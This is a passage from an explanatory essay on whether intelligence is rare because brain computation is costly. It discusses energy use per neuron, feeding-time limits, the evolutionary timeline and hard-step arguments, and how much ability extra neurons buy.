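# Is intelligence rare because computation is expensive? Brain costs, evolutionary timing and the industrial revolution

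## The proposal and the dates it has to explain

Human-level intelligence means enough individual ability and social learning to build a technological civilization. As far as anyone can tell, it has arisen on Earth only once, very recently, and astronomers have found no sign of it elsewhere. One proposed explanation is that it takes a great deal of computation. Brains use energy to process information, and an animal could otherwise put that energy into muscle, immunity or offspring. If human-level intelligence needs a lot of computation, few species may ever be able to support it, and those that do may first need hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Industry would then come late in a planet's history, and most planets would never develop it.

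The closest thing to a canonical statement of the idea is in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a 2024 conversation with the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. Branwen regards intelligence as a search through a huge stock of small programs, with no master algorithm, so a smarter brain is simply one with more computing power for the search. He thinks this helps to explain why human-level intelligence so rarely evolves. Where a problem stays the same across generations, genes can wire in the answer, and an animal born with it will beat one that has to find it through a "colossally expensive, unreliable, glitchy search process". Learning of that kind is worthwhile only for animals that live long, in changing surroundings, and have the resources for it. This is an interview remark with no measurements behind it, and it mixes two explanations, only the first of which is about computation: a general-purpose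 brain might need too much of it, or might be useless in an unchanging niche even if it needed little.

### The chain of claims

Spelled out, the proposal has four parts:

1. Human-level intelligence needs much more computation than most animal brains supply.
2. Computation is costly to a living thing.
3. Because of that cost, brains reach the necessary level late or never.
4. Industry therefore comes late, and intelligence is rare.

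Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The extra ability of humans might come from better wiring, or from cumulative culture (knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone), in which case more computation is not what set humans apart. Computation might use a lot of energy but still be worthwhile, if the skill it provides brings in more food than the brain uses. Animals might have been able to fuel large brains long ago, with the lack of hands or language delaying intelligence instead. High energy needs could also delay intelligence without making it rare, because a process that reliably takes four billion years would finish on every Earth-like planet that lasts that long.

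"Cost" also has two meanings here. The *running cost* is the computation, and so the energy, that a brain uses while it works. The *search cost* is the amount of trial and selection evolution needs to arrive at a design for an intelligent brain. (Branwen's "search" happens inside a brain as it learns, so it is part of the running cost, despite the name.) Either cost could be high while the other is low.

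### Steep costs and high returns

The *computation gradient* is how fast the computation required rises with the level of intelligence. The *return to computation* is the inverse, or how much ability an added unit of computation adds. A steep gradient therefore means a low return. The word "steep" causes most of the confusion. Someone who calls human evolution steep because ability shot up as brains tripled in size is describing a high return, and so a shallow gradient, which is why the word is best kept for the computation gradient.

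The proposal needs both readings, for different periods of history. Steeply rising resource requirements would explain why human-level intelligence evolved slowly, and high returns to intelligence would explain why the last stretch, from ape to industry, was fast. But if every level of intelligence required far more resources than the one below it, the last stretch should have been the slowest, unless something changed as intelligence neared the human level.

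Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the future of AI, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast what that change might have been. In his account, most animals keep small brains because the energy does more good elsewhere, and small animals rarely live long enough to benefit from a long childhood. If half of a population dies every three months, only about one animal in a thousand lives to use what it spent thirty months learning. Shulman argued that humans escaped this limit by entering a self-reinforcing niche. They were already large and long-lived, and language and technology let children learn far more useful things from the people nearby, so the same amount of brain tissue produced more skill. A brain more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, using about 20% of the body's energy, then became worth having. On this account, neurons did not have to use less energy for larger brains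 to evolve, because they had become more useful.

The fast finish may have happened simply because inventions spread in years or centuries, while genes change over many generations. A species that just crosses the threshold might industrialize before its brain evolves much further, whatever the gradient looks like.

### The timeline

Most of the earliest dates come from two papers that reach opposite conclusions but, reassuringly, roughly agree on the dates. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, use them to argue for the view in their title. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that something like humans may have been a probable outcome.

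The record for brains is patchier. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) reports in *The Great Filter* that brain size relative to body size has risen fairly steadily in mammals and birds since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Hanson (1996) dated the first dolphin brains as big as human ones to 15 to 20 million years ago in an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: The Great Filter*, which is an informal source for an important date. *The Emergence of Intelligence*, an older Scientific American article, dates the start of the main brain expansion in hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) to about 2.5 million years ago, with little change between six and four million years ago.

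| Event | Date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.6 billion years ago | Small |
| Earth becomes habitable | 4.5 to 3.9 billion years ago | Depends on when oceans formed and sterilizing impacts stopped (Mills and colleagues) |
| First life | By about 3.7 billion years ago | Earliest evidence ranges from 4.1 to 3.5 billion (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) |
| Complex (eukaryotic) cells | 1.9 to 1.6 billion years ago | Early fossils are hard to classify |
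| Animals with nervous systems | Roughly 600 to 540 million years ago | Nerves seldom fossilize; the first animals may be older |
| Oxygen settles near its modern level | 420 to 400 million years ago | Earlier, temporary peaks are possible |
| Long rise in mammals' relative brain size | From about 66 million years ago | Not found in every group of mammals |
| Mammal brains as large as human brains | 20 to 15 million years ago | Dolphins only; informal source |
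| Growth of hominin brains | From about 2.5 million years ago | Fossil skulls are few |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to 200,000 years ago | Depends on which fossils count |
| Farming | About 12,000 to 10,000 years ago | Began separately in several regions |
| Industry | About 250 years ago | Small |
| Earth too hot, or too short of carbon dioxide, for complex life | 0.8 to 1.9 billion years from now | Depends on the climate model |

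Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 200,000 years for *Homo sapiens*, but fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco have led many researchers to prefer about 300,000. The difference hardly matters on a scale of billions of years. The last row matters much more, because the Sun is slowly brightening and will make Earth unfit for complex life long before it burns out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give complex life another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years, while Mills and colleagues cite models that give the biosphere, or at least land plants, 1.0 to 1.9 billion. Some hardy microbes may survive longer.

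Intelligence came late in Earth's *habitable window*, the span during which a planet can support the life in question, and industry came very soon after human-sized brains. The proposal has to explain both facts. Mills and colleagues put humans 70 to 80% of the way through the window. *A Lonely Universe*, a review essay in Inference, scales Earth's habitable life to a 50-minute experiment in which the present is minute 40 and human-like intelligence appeared about a second ago. On that scale, *Homo sapiens* has existed for less than a fifth of a second, and the industrial age has lasted less than a thousandth of a second.

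Both facts need qualifying. Whether humans evolved late depends on the starting point. Measured from the arrival of near-modern oxygen, they appeared between a sixth and a third of the way through the available time, which is not late. Industry did follow soon after human-sized brains in hominins, but if the dolphin date is right, brains of that size had already existed for at least fifty times as long as *Homo sapiens* without producing any industry. Even that interval is under half a percent of Earth's history. Dolphins are also large animals without hands, so their example is evidence that brain size is not sufficient for industry, but it is weak evidence on whether brain size is necessary.

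Nervous systems appeared only about 600 million years ago, so the energy needed to run a brain can explain at most the last 13% or so of Earth's history, not the four billion years before that.

### Slow climb, environmental gate, hard step

A *slow climb* is a reliable, gradual process that takes a long time because there is far to go, with luck having little effect. Expensive computation fits most naturally here: brains grow a little whenever a lineage can support a slightly larger one, until eventually one is big enough. The steady rise that Hanson reports in mammals and birds looks like a slow climb, but it is ambiguous evidence. A study of 511 living and fossil mammal species found that the trend differed widely between groups and was absent in some. The largest brain on the planet would also tend to grow without any general push towards intelligence, simply because species diversify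 in all directions.

An *environmental gate* is a physical condition that must be met before a development can happen. Oxygen is the best-studied example. Researchers estimate that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's atmospheric oxygen, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and that open fires need about 88%. Mills and colleagues conclude that Earth's air ruled out both humans and combustion-based industry for the first 91% of the planet's history. They add that a gate can explain why something did not happen earlier, but not how it happened. Oxygen has been adequate for some 400 million years, so an account that relies on this gate needs something else to explain the delay since then, such as a slow increase in brain size.

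A *hard step* is a necessary chance event whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983. He noted that humans appeared after a time comparable to the Sun's whole lifespan. This is a strange coincidence, because the Sun's lifespan depends on nuclear physics and the pace of evolution depends on biology, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar. If intelligence normally evolved quickly, Carter reasoned, people should find themselves on a much younger Earth. He concluded that it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, and that Earth was a lucky exception. He suggested two hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

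Carter's conclusion sounds perverse until one adds the *selection effect*: the bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where intelligence did evolve. If it evolves on one planet in a trillion, everyone who ever wonders about the matter lives on such a planet. Shulman and Bostrom point out that observers will therefore see intelligence in their own planet's past no matter how hard it is to evolve, so its existence on Earth says little about the odds elsewhere. The same goes for life's early start, which many people take as a sign that life begins easily. In a second paper from the same year, Hanson (1998) argues that it need not be one, because a planet where life began late may have had no time left to produce anyone who could notice. (How the waiting times work out is a question of probability theory, and the mathematics gives each explanation a different signature.)

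Carter considered whether something had delayed an otherwise easy process, but he dismissed the idea because he could not think of a reason for such a delay. The gate is such a reason, and this is the core of Mills and colleagues' case against him, though they do not claim to have refuted hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who side with Carter, accept that a model explaining the long delays without rare chance events could overturn their conclusion. Expensive computation could form part of such a model, but only the part that involves brains.

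The *Great Filter* is Hanson's name for whatever stops most dead matter from becoming an expanding, visible civilization. Hanson lists nine stages on that path, from the right kind of star to the colonization of space. Since nobody sees any colonized galaxies, at least one stage must be far harder than it looks. The seventh stage is "tool-using animals with big brains". If intelligence is rare because of the computation it requires, a good part of the filter should be at that stage.

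Hanson himself doubts it. In *Brain Size Is Not A Filter*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the biggest brains have kept getting bigger for half a billion years, that human-sized ones appeared only very recently, and that human-level intelligence followed quickly, so this stage can't have been much of an obstacle. This is some evidence against a hard step between big brains and civilization. It is weaker evidence that big brains evolve easily, because our only half-billion-year record comes from a planet where they did evolve.

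## What a brain's computation costs an animal

The human brain makes up only about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, measured in adults at rest. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) puts the energy share in other vertebrates at 2 to 10%. The share is highest in human children. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) used brain scans to calculate that the brain's demand peaks in childhood, when it equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of a child's daily energy needs. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* gives 65% for newborns, although estimates for that age vary considerably.

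Thinking hard barely changes these figures. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes how the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory reviewed scanning studies and found that a brain busy with a task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one. An animal has to supply its whole brain with energy day and night, so it can't save much by thinking less. The energy it needs depends on the size of its brain and hardly at all on how much it thinks.

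### The price of a neuron

Herculano-Houzel combined published measurements of glucose use with her own group's neuron counts for six species: mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, yet glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across the six species and showed no trend with brain size. The average was about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day per billion neurons, including the energy used by the support cells that help to fuel them. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain need 516 kcal a day. The human total is high because the brain has so many neurons, each using an amount of energy typical for these species.

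This means that energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons only doubles the energy. If the computation gradient is steep, there must be another reason, most obviously the number of extra neurons that each further level of intelligence requires.

The average energy use per neuron comes from only six species in two groups of mammals, which is too few to establish a general law. Energy use also differs greatly within the brain. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. According to *From fossils to mind*, the human cerebellum has roughly 80% of the brain's neurons but uses only about 10% of its energy, while the cortex has about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60% of the energy. The average is still usable for whole brains because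 the two structures increase in size roughly together across mammals. A lineage that added only cortex would need about 15.5 kcal a day for each billion neurons it added.

Constant energy use per neuron may not mean constant energy use per unit of computation. Much of a brain's processing happens at synapses, the contact points between neurons, and *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* estimates that a synapse in a large primate brain may use a fifth or a sixth as much glucose as one in a rodent or a cat. Measured per synapse, computation took less energy as primate brains grew.

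The cortex uses far more energy to send signals between neurons than to compute. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, define computation as the work a neuron does in combining its inputs, and count separately the energy used to pass the result to other neurons. The preprint of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication 3.5 watts, out of the roughly 20 watts usually quoted for the whole brain. A neuron that reaches no other cell is useless, so the energy an animal needs for computation has to include both.

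### When a larger brain is worth having

Natural selection doesn't compare the total cost of a brain with its total benefit. What counts is the next neuron. Suppose that one more neuron would add *b* to an animal's fitness (its expected number of surviving descendants). The neuron uses an amount of energy *k*, each unit of which would have added *v* to fitness if the animal had spent it on something else. Let *c* stand for the other costs, such as slower growth. Selection then favours a larger brain only while

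*b* > *k* × *v* + *c*

and growth stops when the two sides are equal. A brain may be worth far more than it costs and still have no reason to grow, because the next neuron would add too little.

A change in any of these terms can restart growth. Neurons can become more useful, as Shulman thinks they did for humans because of language and technology. They can also come to use less energy, or food can become so plentiful that the energy matters less. How much the energy matters varies enormously between species. A 30-gram mouse uses about 5 kcal a day by the standard formula for mammals, so an extra billion neurons, just over 1% of the human number, would more than double its need for food.

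*A model for brain life history evolution* (2017) describes a mathematical model in which selection favours a large brain when an animal's success in getting food depends steeply on skill, when its surroundings demand a lot of skill, and when those skills are essential but take the brain a lot of energy to maintain. With suitable settings, the model produced brains and bodies of about the size of ancient humans', although its individuals faced nature alone apart from some care from their mothers. Language and culture may therefore be unnecessary for a brain of that size. The result weakens the assumption that only social life could have made the extra neurons worthwhile, though it isn't evidence that evolution took the same route.

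### How many neurons a day's food can support

The best-known attempt to turn energy into a limit on brain size comes from Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*. They asked how long a primate would have to eat each day to support a given body and brain on raw food. Their calculation has three parts, where *M* is body mass in kilograms:

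- In an hour of feeding, a primate takes in 25.4 × *M*^0.526 kcal.
- Its body needs 70 × *M*^0.75 kcal a day.
- Its brain needs another 6 kcal a day for each billion neurons.

According to the first formula, a 70 kg person eating a wild primate's diet would take in about 237 kcal per hour of feeding. The body needs about 1,690 kcal a day and the brain 516, or roughly 2,200 in total, which would take a little over nine hours to eat. If the same body had a gorilla's 33 billion neurons, the total would fall to about 1,890 kcal, or eight hours of feeding. The human brain's additional neurons therefore require about 80 more minutes of eating a day.

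Beyond a certain size, a bigger body leaves less energy for the brain, because food intake rises with roughly the square root of body mass while the body's own needs rise faster. A primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs about 24 kg. At ten hours, which Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel take as the practical maximum, the limit is 113 billion neurons in a body of 64 kg. They applied the same reasoning to fossil relatives of humans, inferring neuron numbers from skull size.

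| Species | Neurons | Hours of feeding a day on raw food |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 8.8 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 35 billion | 7.3 to 7.5 |
| *Homo habilis* | 40 billion | 7.3 to 7.5 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion | More than 8 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 86 billion | More than 9 |

Gorillas feed for almost eight hours a day on average and up to ten in bad conditions, and orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that great apes are already near the limit, and that *Homo erectus* got past it by cooking. Cooked food is easier to chew and digest, so it supplies more energy per hour of eating. Cooking would also have left more time for activities in which a large brain is useful.

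The rough match between predicted and observed feeding times in living apes does little to confirm the calculation. Nobody measured how much food these animals take in per hour. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated it by dividing each species' expected energy needs by the hours it spends feeding, so the formula was bound to give back roughly the same hours. Gorillas also eat a lot of leaves, which provide few calories for the time they take to eat, and National Geographic pointed out that this alone might explain why their brains aren't larger.

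*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) disputes the intake formula because it comes from primates that live mostly on plants, whereas early humans also ate meat and seeds. Present-day hunter-gatherers such as the Hadza of Tanzania forage for three to five hours a day and, by Cornélio and colleagues' estimate, obtain 430 to 1,000 kcal an hour. At 440 kcal an hour, the 70-kg person in the example needs only five hours. Getting food about twice as fast is therefore enough to remove the limit, and there are several ways to do that.

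Some of their other arguments are weaker. They calculate that a gorilla could support about as many neurons as *Homo erectus* by losing 10 kg, but this assumes that the lighter gorilla would gather just as much food. They also found that mice kept their weight as well on raw beef as on cooked beef, but the experiment lasted only four days and its result conflicts with an earlier one.

The archaeological evidence for cooking as the cause of early brain growth is weaker than the evidence for meat and stone tools. Clear signs that people controlled fire go back only about 790,000 years, by which time brains had been growing for well over a million years. People may have cooked earlier, since early hearths may not have survived, but meat eating and stone tools left traces from about the time brains began to grow. Cooking may have helped feed later brain growth without having started it.

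### Where the extra energy came from

If early humans did not eat more, they must have used less energy elsewhere. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that they did so by having a smaller gut. Their *expensive-tissue hypothesis* starts from the fact that humans have a smaller digestive tract than expected for a primate of their size. A better diet would have allowed the gut to shrink, and because digestive tissue uses a lot of energy, this would have left more for the brain.

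The hypothesis predicts that mammals with relatively large brains should have relatively small guts. Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested this in 2011 on 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. Cornélio and colleagues report that Navarrete's team corrected for body fat, which can distort comparisons of body size, and found no trade-off between the size of the brain and that of the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis as a general rule for mammals. Humans could still be an exception, though one species can't establish much.

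The human brain's extra energy may also have come from muscle. Scientific American's *How did human brains get to be so big* describes research at Duke University that suggests fuel shifted from muscle to brain. The article also gives the traditional view that humans burn no more calories than other primates of their size. If that is right, humans must have supplied the brain's extra energy by using less elsewhere.

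Herman Pontzer and colleagues challenged that view in 2016. They measured the total daily energy use of people and great apes with isotope-labelled water, and found that people used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos after allowing for body size and activity. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, a human brain needs about 340 kcal a day more than an orangutan's, so an increase of this size would cover the whole difference without any organ having to shrink. Researchers still dispute how to make such comparisons. *Metabolic Scaling, Energy Allocation Tradeoffs, and the Evolution of Humans' Unique Metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that also corrects for body composition, temperature and the relatedness of species, and its results differ from those of earlier analyses. For now, a larger energy budget seems to be a better explanation than a smaller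 gut for how humans fuel their brains.

The brain's own energy needs may also have changed. Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023), in *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, scanned 30 people and compared glucose use with signalling between brain regions. Gram for gram, the frontoparietal networks used about 67% more energy than the networks for sensation and movement. The frontoparietal networks serve functions such as planning and attention, and they expanded most in human evolution. The regions that used the most energy also had the most activity from neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that adjust how readily neurons respond to one another.

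*Human intelligence*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the human brain's energy use must have risen at an accelerating rate as these regions expanded. That goes beyond the data, because Castrillon and colleagues scanned only living humans. A macaque's frontal networks might use just as much energy relative to the rest of its brain. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Herculano-Houzel's finding that the average human neuron uses about as much glucose as the average mouse neuron, although both could be true if other parts of the human brain use relatively little energy.

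Fossils offer some independent support for a rise in energy use per gram of brain. Researchers can estimate the blood supply to an extinct species' brain from the size of the skull openings its arteries passed through. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* found that blood flow in human ancestors rose with brain volume to the power of 1.41. Between *Homo habilis*, with a brain of about 600 cubic centimetres, and *Homo sapiens*, with about 1,350, volume rose by a factor of 2.25 and blood flow by a factor of about 3.1. Blood flow is only a stand-in for energy use, but if it is a fair one, each gram of brain came to use more energy just as brains were growing fastest.

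### Childhood, birth and wiring

Besides requiring food, a child's brain slows the body's growth, because it uses so much energy that little remains. Kuzawa and colleagues found that the body grows most slowly when the brain's demand is highest. They think this is why human childhood is so long. When animals grow slowly, fewer survive to adulthood, which is the same obstacle Shulman described for learning.

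Mothers supply some of the energy that their offspring's brains need to grow. The *maternal energy hypothesis* holds that brain size depends on how much energy a mother can provide during pregnancy and early life. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes it as well supported for humans and other large-brained apes, but notes that no single energy hypothesis works for all mammals. Anthropologists have long suspected that birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through a pelvis adapted to upright walking. This limit could apply only to two-legged animals with large-headed young, so it can't explain why intelligence is rare in general.

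Wiring is a more general problem. As a brain grows, signals have farther to travel, and they arrive later unless the axons (the fibres that carry them) become thicker. Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Larger brains therefore have some delay and lack many of the long connections they would need to stay equally well linked. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of their volume. Making everything smaller isn't an option either, because axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres start to fire at random.

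These diminishing returns bring the proposal closer to a steep gradient than the energy use per neuron does, but how quickly they set in depends on the lineage. In most mammals neurons get bigger as brains do, while in primates they stay almost the same size and remain tightly packed. Humans fit roughly 100 billion neurons (an older and rounder figure than 86 billion) into 1.4 kg of brain. A rodent with that many would need a brain of 45 kg. If Herculano-Houzel's constant energy use per neuron held at such sizes, the rodent brain would use no more energy than the human one, but its bulk and slowness would rule it out. *Beyond scaling*, a 2026 paper, also treats wiring as a limit to which different groups responded differently: rodents kept their brains small, while primates limited long-range connections to a smaller fraction of their neurons.

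### Cheaper neurons in birds

Birds also have complex brains, and they are the best evidence that the amount of energy a neuron needs isn't fixed. They have many more neurons than mammals of similar size. To find out how birds can fuel so many neurons, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, injected pigeons with a radioactive form of glucose and followed it through the brain with a scanner. They divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons and got about a third of the mammalian average. The pigeon figure is equivalent to about 2 kcal a day per billion neurons. At that rate, a human number of neurons would need around 170 kcal a day.

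The measurements come from only ten birds of one species, four awake and six under anaesthetic, and the neuron counts come from a separate study. Even so, a fair amount of error would not erase a threefold difference. Nobody yet knows the cause. Bird neurons are small, but von Eugen considers the difference too large for size alone to explain. Technology Networks' *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons* lists high body temperature and the layout of the bird brain as other possible causes.

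If neurons use less energy, animals should evolve more of them, and birds do have more neurons for a given body size. Their total is still well below that of apes, though. Ravens and large macaws have roughly two to three billion neurons, while even a macaque monkey has 6.4 billion. Flight could be one reason, because a flying animal has to lift every extra gram of brain. Body size could be another, since small animals eat little and have little room in their heads.

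Neurons that use less energy and freedom from the demands of flight are not enough to give a bird a large brain. An ostrich doesn't fly and outweighs most people, yet its brain weighs only about 40 grams. The more likely reason is that an ostrich would gain too little from extra neurons, even if they used very little energy.

### Large animals that could have afforded it

The same reasoning applies to large mammals. The formula that gives 5 kcal a day for a mouse gives about 7,400 for a 500-kg animal. A human brain's 516 kcal would be 7% of that, a smaller share than the 9% or so that monkeys and apes use for their brains. For a five-tonne elephant it would be just over 1%. Large grazers spend much of the day eating, so even a few per cent matters, but it would hardly rule out such a brain. Mammals of this size have existed for tens of millions of years.

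Elephants and whales evolved larger brains than humans, but *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* notes that they have fewer neurons in the cortex. A large energy budget evidently doesn't ensure that neurons appear where human intelligence seems to need them.

The energy a brain uses therefore explains very well why small animals, which are most animals, have small brains. In large animals, it explains why brains don't grow without some benefit, but the lack of a benefit is the main reason they stay the size they are. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* separates explanations based on constraints from those based on opportunities. Energy is a constraint because it can keep a lineage from evolving a larger brain but doesn't make a larger brain useful.

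The brain's energy use also doesn't explain why human ancestors evolved larger brains when they did. A neuron uses about the same amount of energy in rodents and primates, so that amount can't have suddenly fallen some 2.5 million years ago, and fossil evidence on blood flow suggests that brain tissue came to use more energy. The food supply or the usefulness of extra neurons must have changed instead. The two are hard to separate, because better hunting and toolmaking provide more food and also make it more useful to have a brain that can learn these skills. This cycle could in principle have begun in any large, sociable animal with good hands, and the energy figures don't explain why it began only then.

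## How much ability extra computation buys

Energy use per neuron barely differs between mice and humans, so the steepness of the computation gradient depends mostly on how many extra neurons each further level of intelligence requires. That number is hard to measure because researchers can't triple the neurons in a chimpanzee's brain and observe what it learns to do.

### Three shapes for the gradient

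Let *I* stand for an animal's ability and *C*(*I*) for the computation it needs to reach that ability. The computation gradient is the slope of this function, which could have several shapes:

- In a *power law*, *C* is proportional to *I*^*p*. If *p* is 2, doubling ability always takes four times the computation.
- In an *exponential*, every added point of ability multiplies the computation by the same factor.
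- With a *threshold*, extra computation changes nothing until it reaches a critical amount, and then a new ability appears at once.

Suppose an animal with 10 points of ability evolves a brain three times as large, roughly the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and its brain then triples again. If computation rises in proportion to the number of neurons, the results are as follows.

| Shape | Ability after one tripling | Ability after two | What the next neuron adds after one tripling, compared with before |
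|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, *p* = 1 | 30 | 90 | 100% |
| Power law, *p* = 2 | 17.3 | 30 | 58% |
| Power law, *p* = 3 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 48% |
| Exponential, doubling with each point | 11.6 | 13.2 | 33% |
| Exponential, tenfold with each point | 10.5 | 11.0 | 33% |
| Threshold | 10, or a jump | 10, or a jump | Nothing, except at the threshold |

The last column matters more than the totals because selection acts on the ability that each additional neuron adds. The exponentials look worse in the middle columns than in the last one, where the next neuron after a tripling still adds a third as much ability as it did before. A brain could grow to that size if each point of ability became three times as valuable to the animal, or if energy became correspondingly easier to get. The same rule is a severe obstacle over a longer range. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse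 brain, so under an exponential its last neuron would add only 1/1,200 as much ability as the mouse's.

Which shape fits also depends on how one measures ability. Suppose computation doubles with every point on some test. If a researcher replaces each score *I* with 2^*I*, computation now rises in a straight line with ability, although the animals have not changed. Test points have no natural unit, so whether the gradient is exponential depends on the choice of scale.

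Evolution does supply a scale, because selection rewards ability only through fitness. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, separates two returns that are easy to confuse: how much better an animal thinks with a larger brain, and how many more descendants it has because it thinks better. If *W*(*I*) is the fitness that comes with ability *I*, one more unit of computation adds

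*W*′(*I*) / *C*′(*I*)

which is the slope of the fitness curve divided by the slope of the computation curve. Changing the scale of ability changes both slopes by the same factor, so the answer stays the same. For a single neuron, this is the *b* in the condition for brain growth in the previous section. Fitness is much harder to measure than a test score, though, and most of the evidence concerns *C* alone.

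### Large brains with few cortical neurons

Across distantly related mammals, whole-brain size is a poor guide to ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain had three times as many neurons as a human's, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, where they may help control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants make. The elephant's cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but had only a third as many neurons.

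| Species | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion | About 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

The whale figure is disputed. Researchers had used stereology, which counts cells in tissue samples and scales up, to estimate that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, instead liquefied an entire half-brain, counted the cell nuclei in small samples of the liquid, and doubled the result. They got a quarter of the earlier number and suspect that the stereological studies sampled too little tissue.

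Pilot whales are the more important case. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology to estimate that this large dolphin has over 37 billion cortical neurons, more than any other mammal studied, including humans. Avelino-de-Souza's group expects about 3 billion, based on the pattern in related animals. The minke whale result makes the lower figure more believable, but it comes from one animal of a different species. Resolving the twelvefold disagreement requires a new count in a pilot whale.

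If the lower figures are right, humans have the most cortical neurons of any species counted so far, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think this explains human ability. They had earlier proposed that ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, but they had to change this hypothesis because elephants have far more of these neurons than humans do. It is reasonable to exclude neurons that probably serve the trunk. But since the researchers narrowed their measure in a way that puts humans first, the human ranking is not much evidence that the new measure is right.

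### What animals do in tests

Neuron counts alone don't measure ability; the animals also have to be tested. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes two tests that MacLean and colleagues gave to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, watched it move, and then had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder without grabbing at the food through the wall. Absolute brain volume predicted a species' success better than any other factor they examined, and social group size was not a strong predictor.

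Both tests measure whether an animal can hold back a movement, which is much narrower than general intelligence. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* describes this skill as an undemanding form of mental control, well below giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The scores also can't rise above 100%, so they may rank species but can't show how far ability extends beyond the test. This seriously limits their use for estimating the shape of *C*(*I*).

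The link with brain size may not hold for mammals in general. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyses the same data and finds a statistically significant link among monkeys and apes (*p* < 0.01) but no detectable link among other mammals (*p* = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only group to beat chance when the food moved. The other groups were small, with only three species of bird, so their failure is weak evidence that they lack the skill.

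The raven study found that three members of the crow family did as well as great apes at motor self-regulation, despite far smaller brains. Yet Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, a commentary on that work, points out that among the birds, larger brains predicted higher scores. The simplest reading is that a larger brain helps within a group, but groups differ in how much brain they need for the same performance. Birds and apes differ less in neuron count than in brain volume, though apes still have more neurons.

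Other comparisons give some support to the general claim that brain size predicts ability. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, cites a study of 39 carnivore species in which those with larger brains relative to their bodies solved more problems, and another in which larger-brained dog breeds were better at holding back an action. It also describes the general claim as "highly controversial". Some of these studies use absolute brain size and others relative size, and researchers who can choose between the two have two chances to find a correlation.

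### Brain size among people

Comparing people avoids the problem of finding one test for elephants, crows and apes. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in large brain-scan studies, brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.25 to 0.3. Brain size therefore accounts for only 6 to 9% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). Some of that link may not be causal, because good nutrition may both enlarge a child's brain and improve test scores in other ways.

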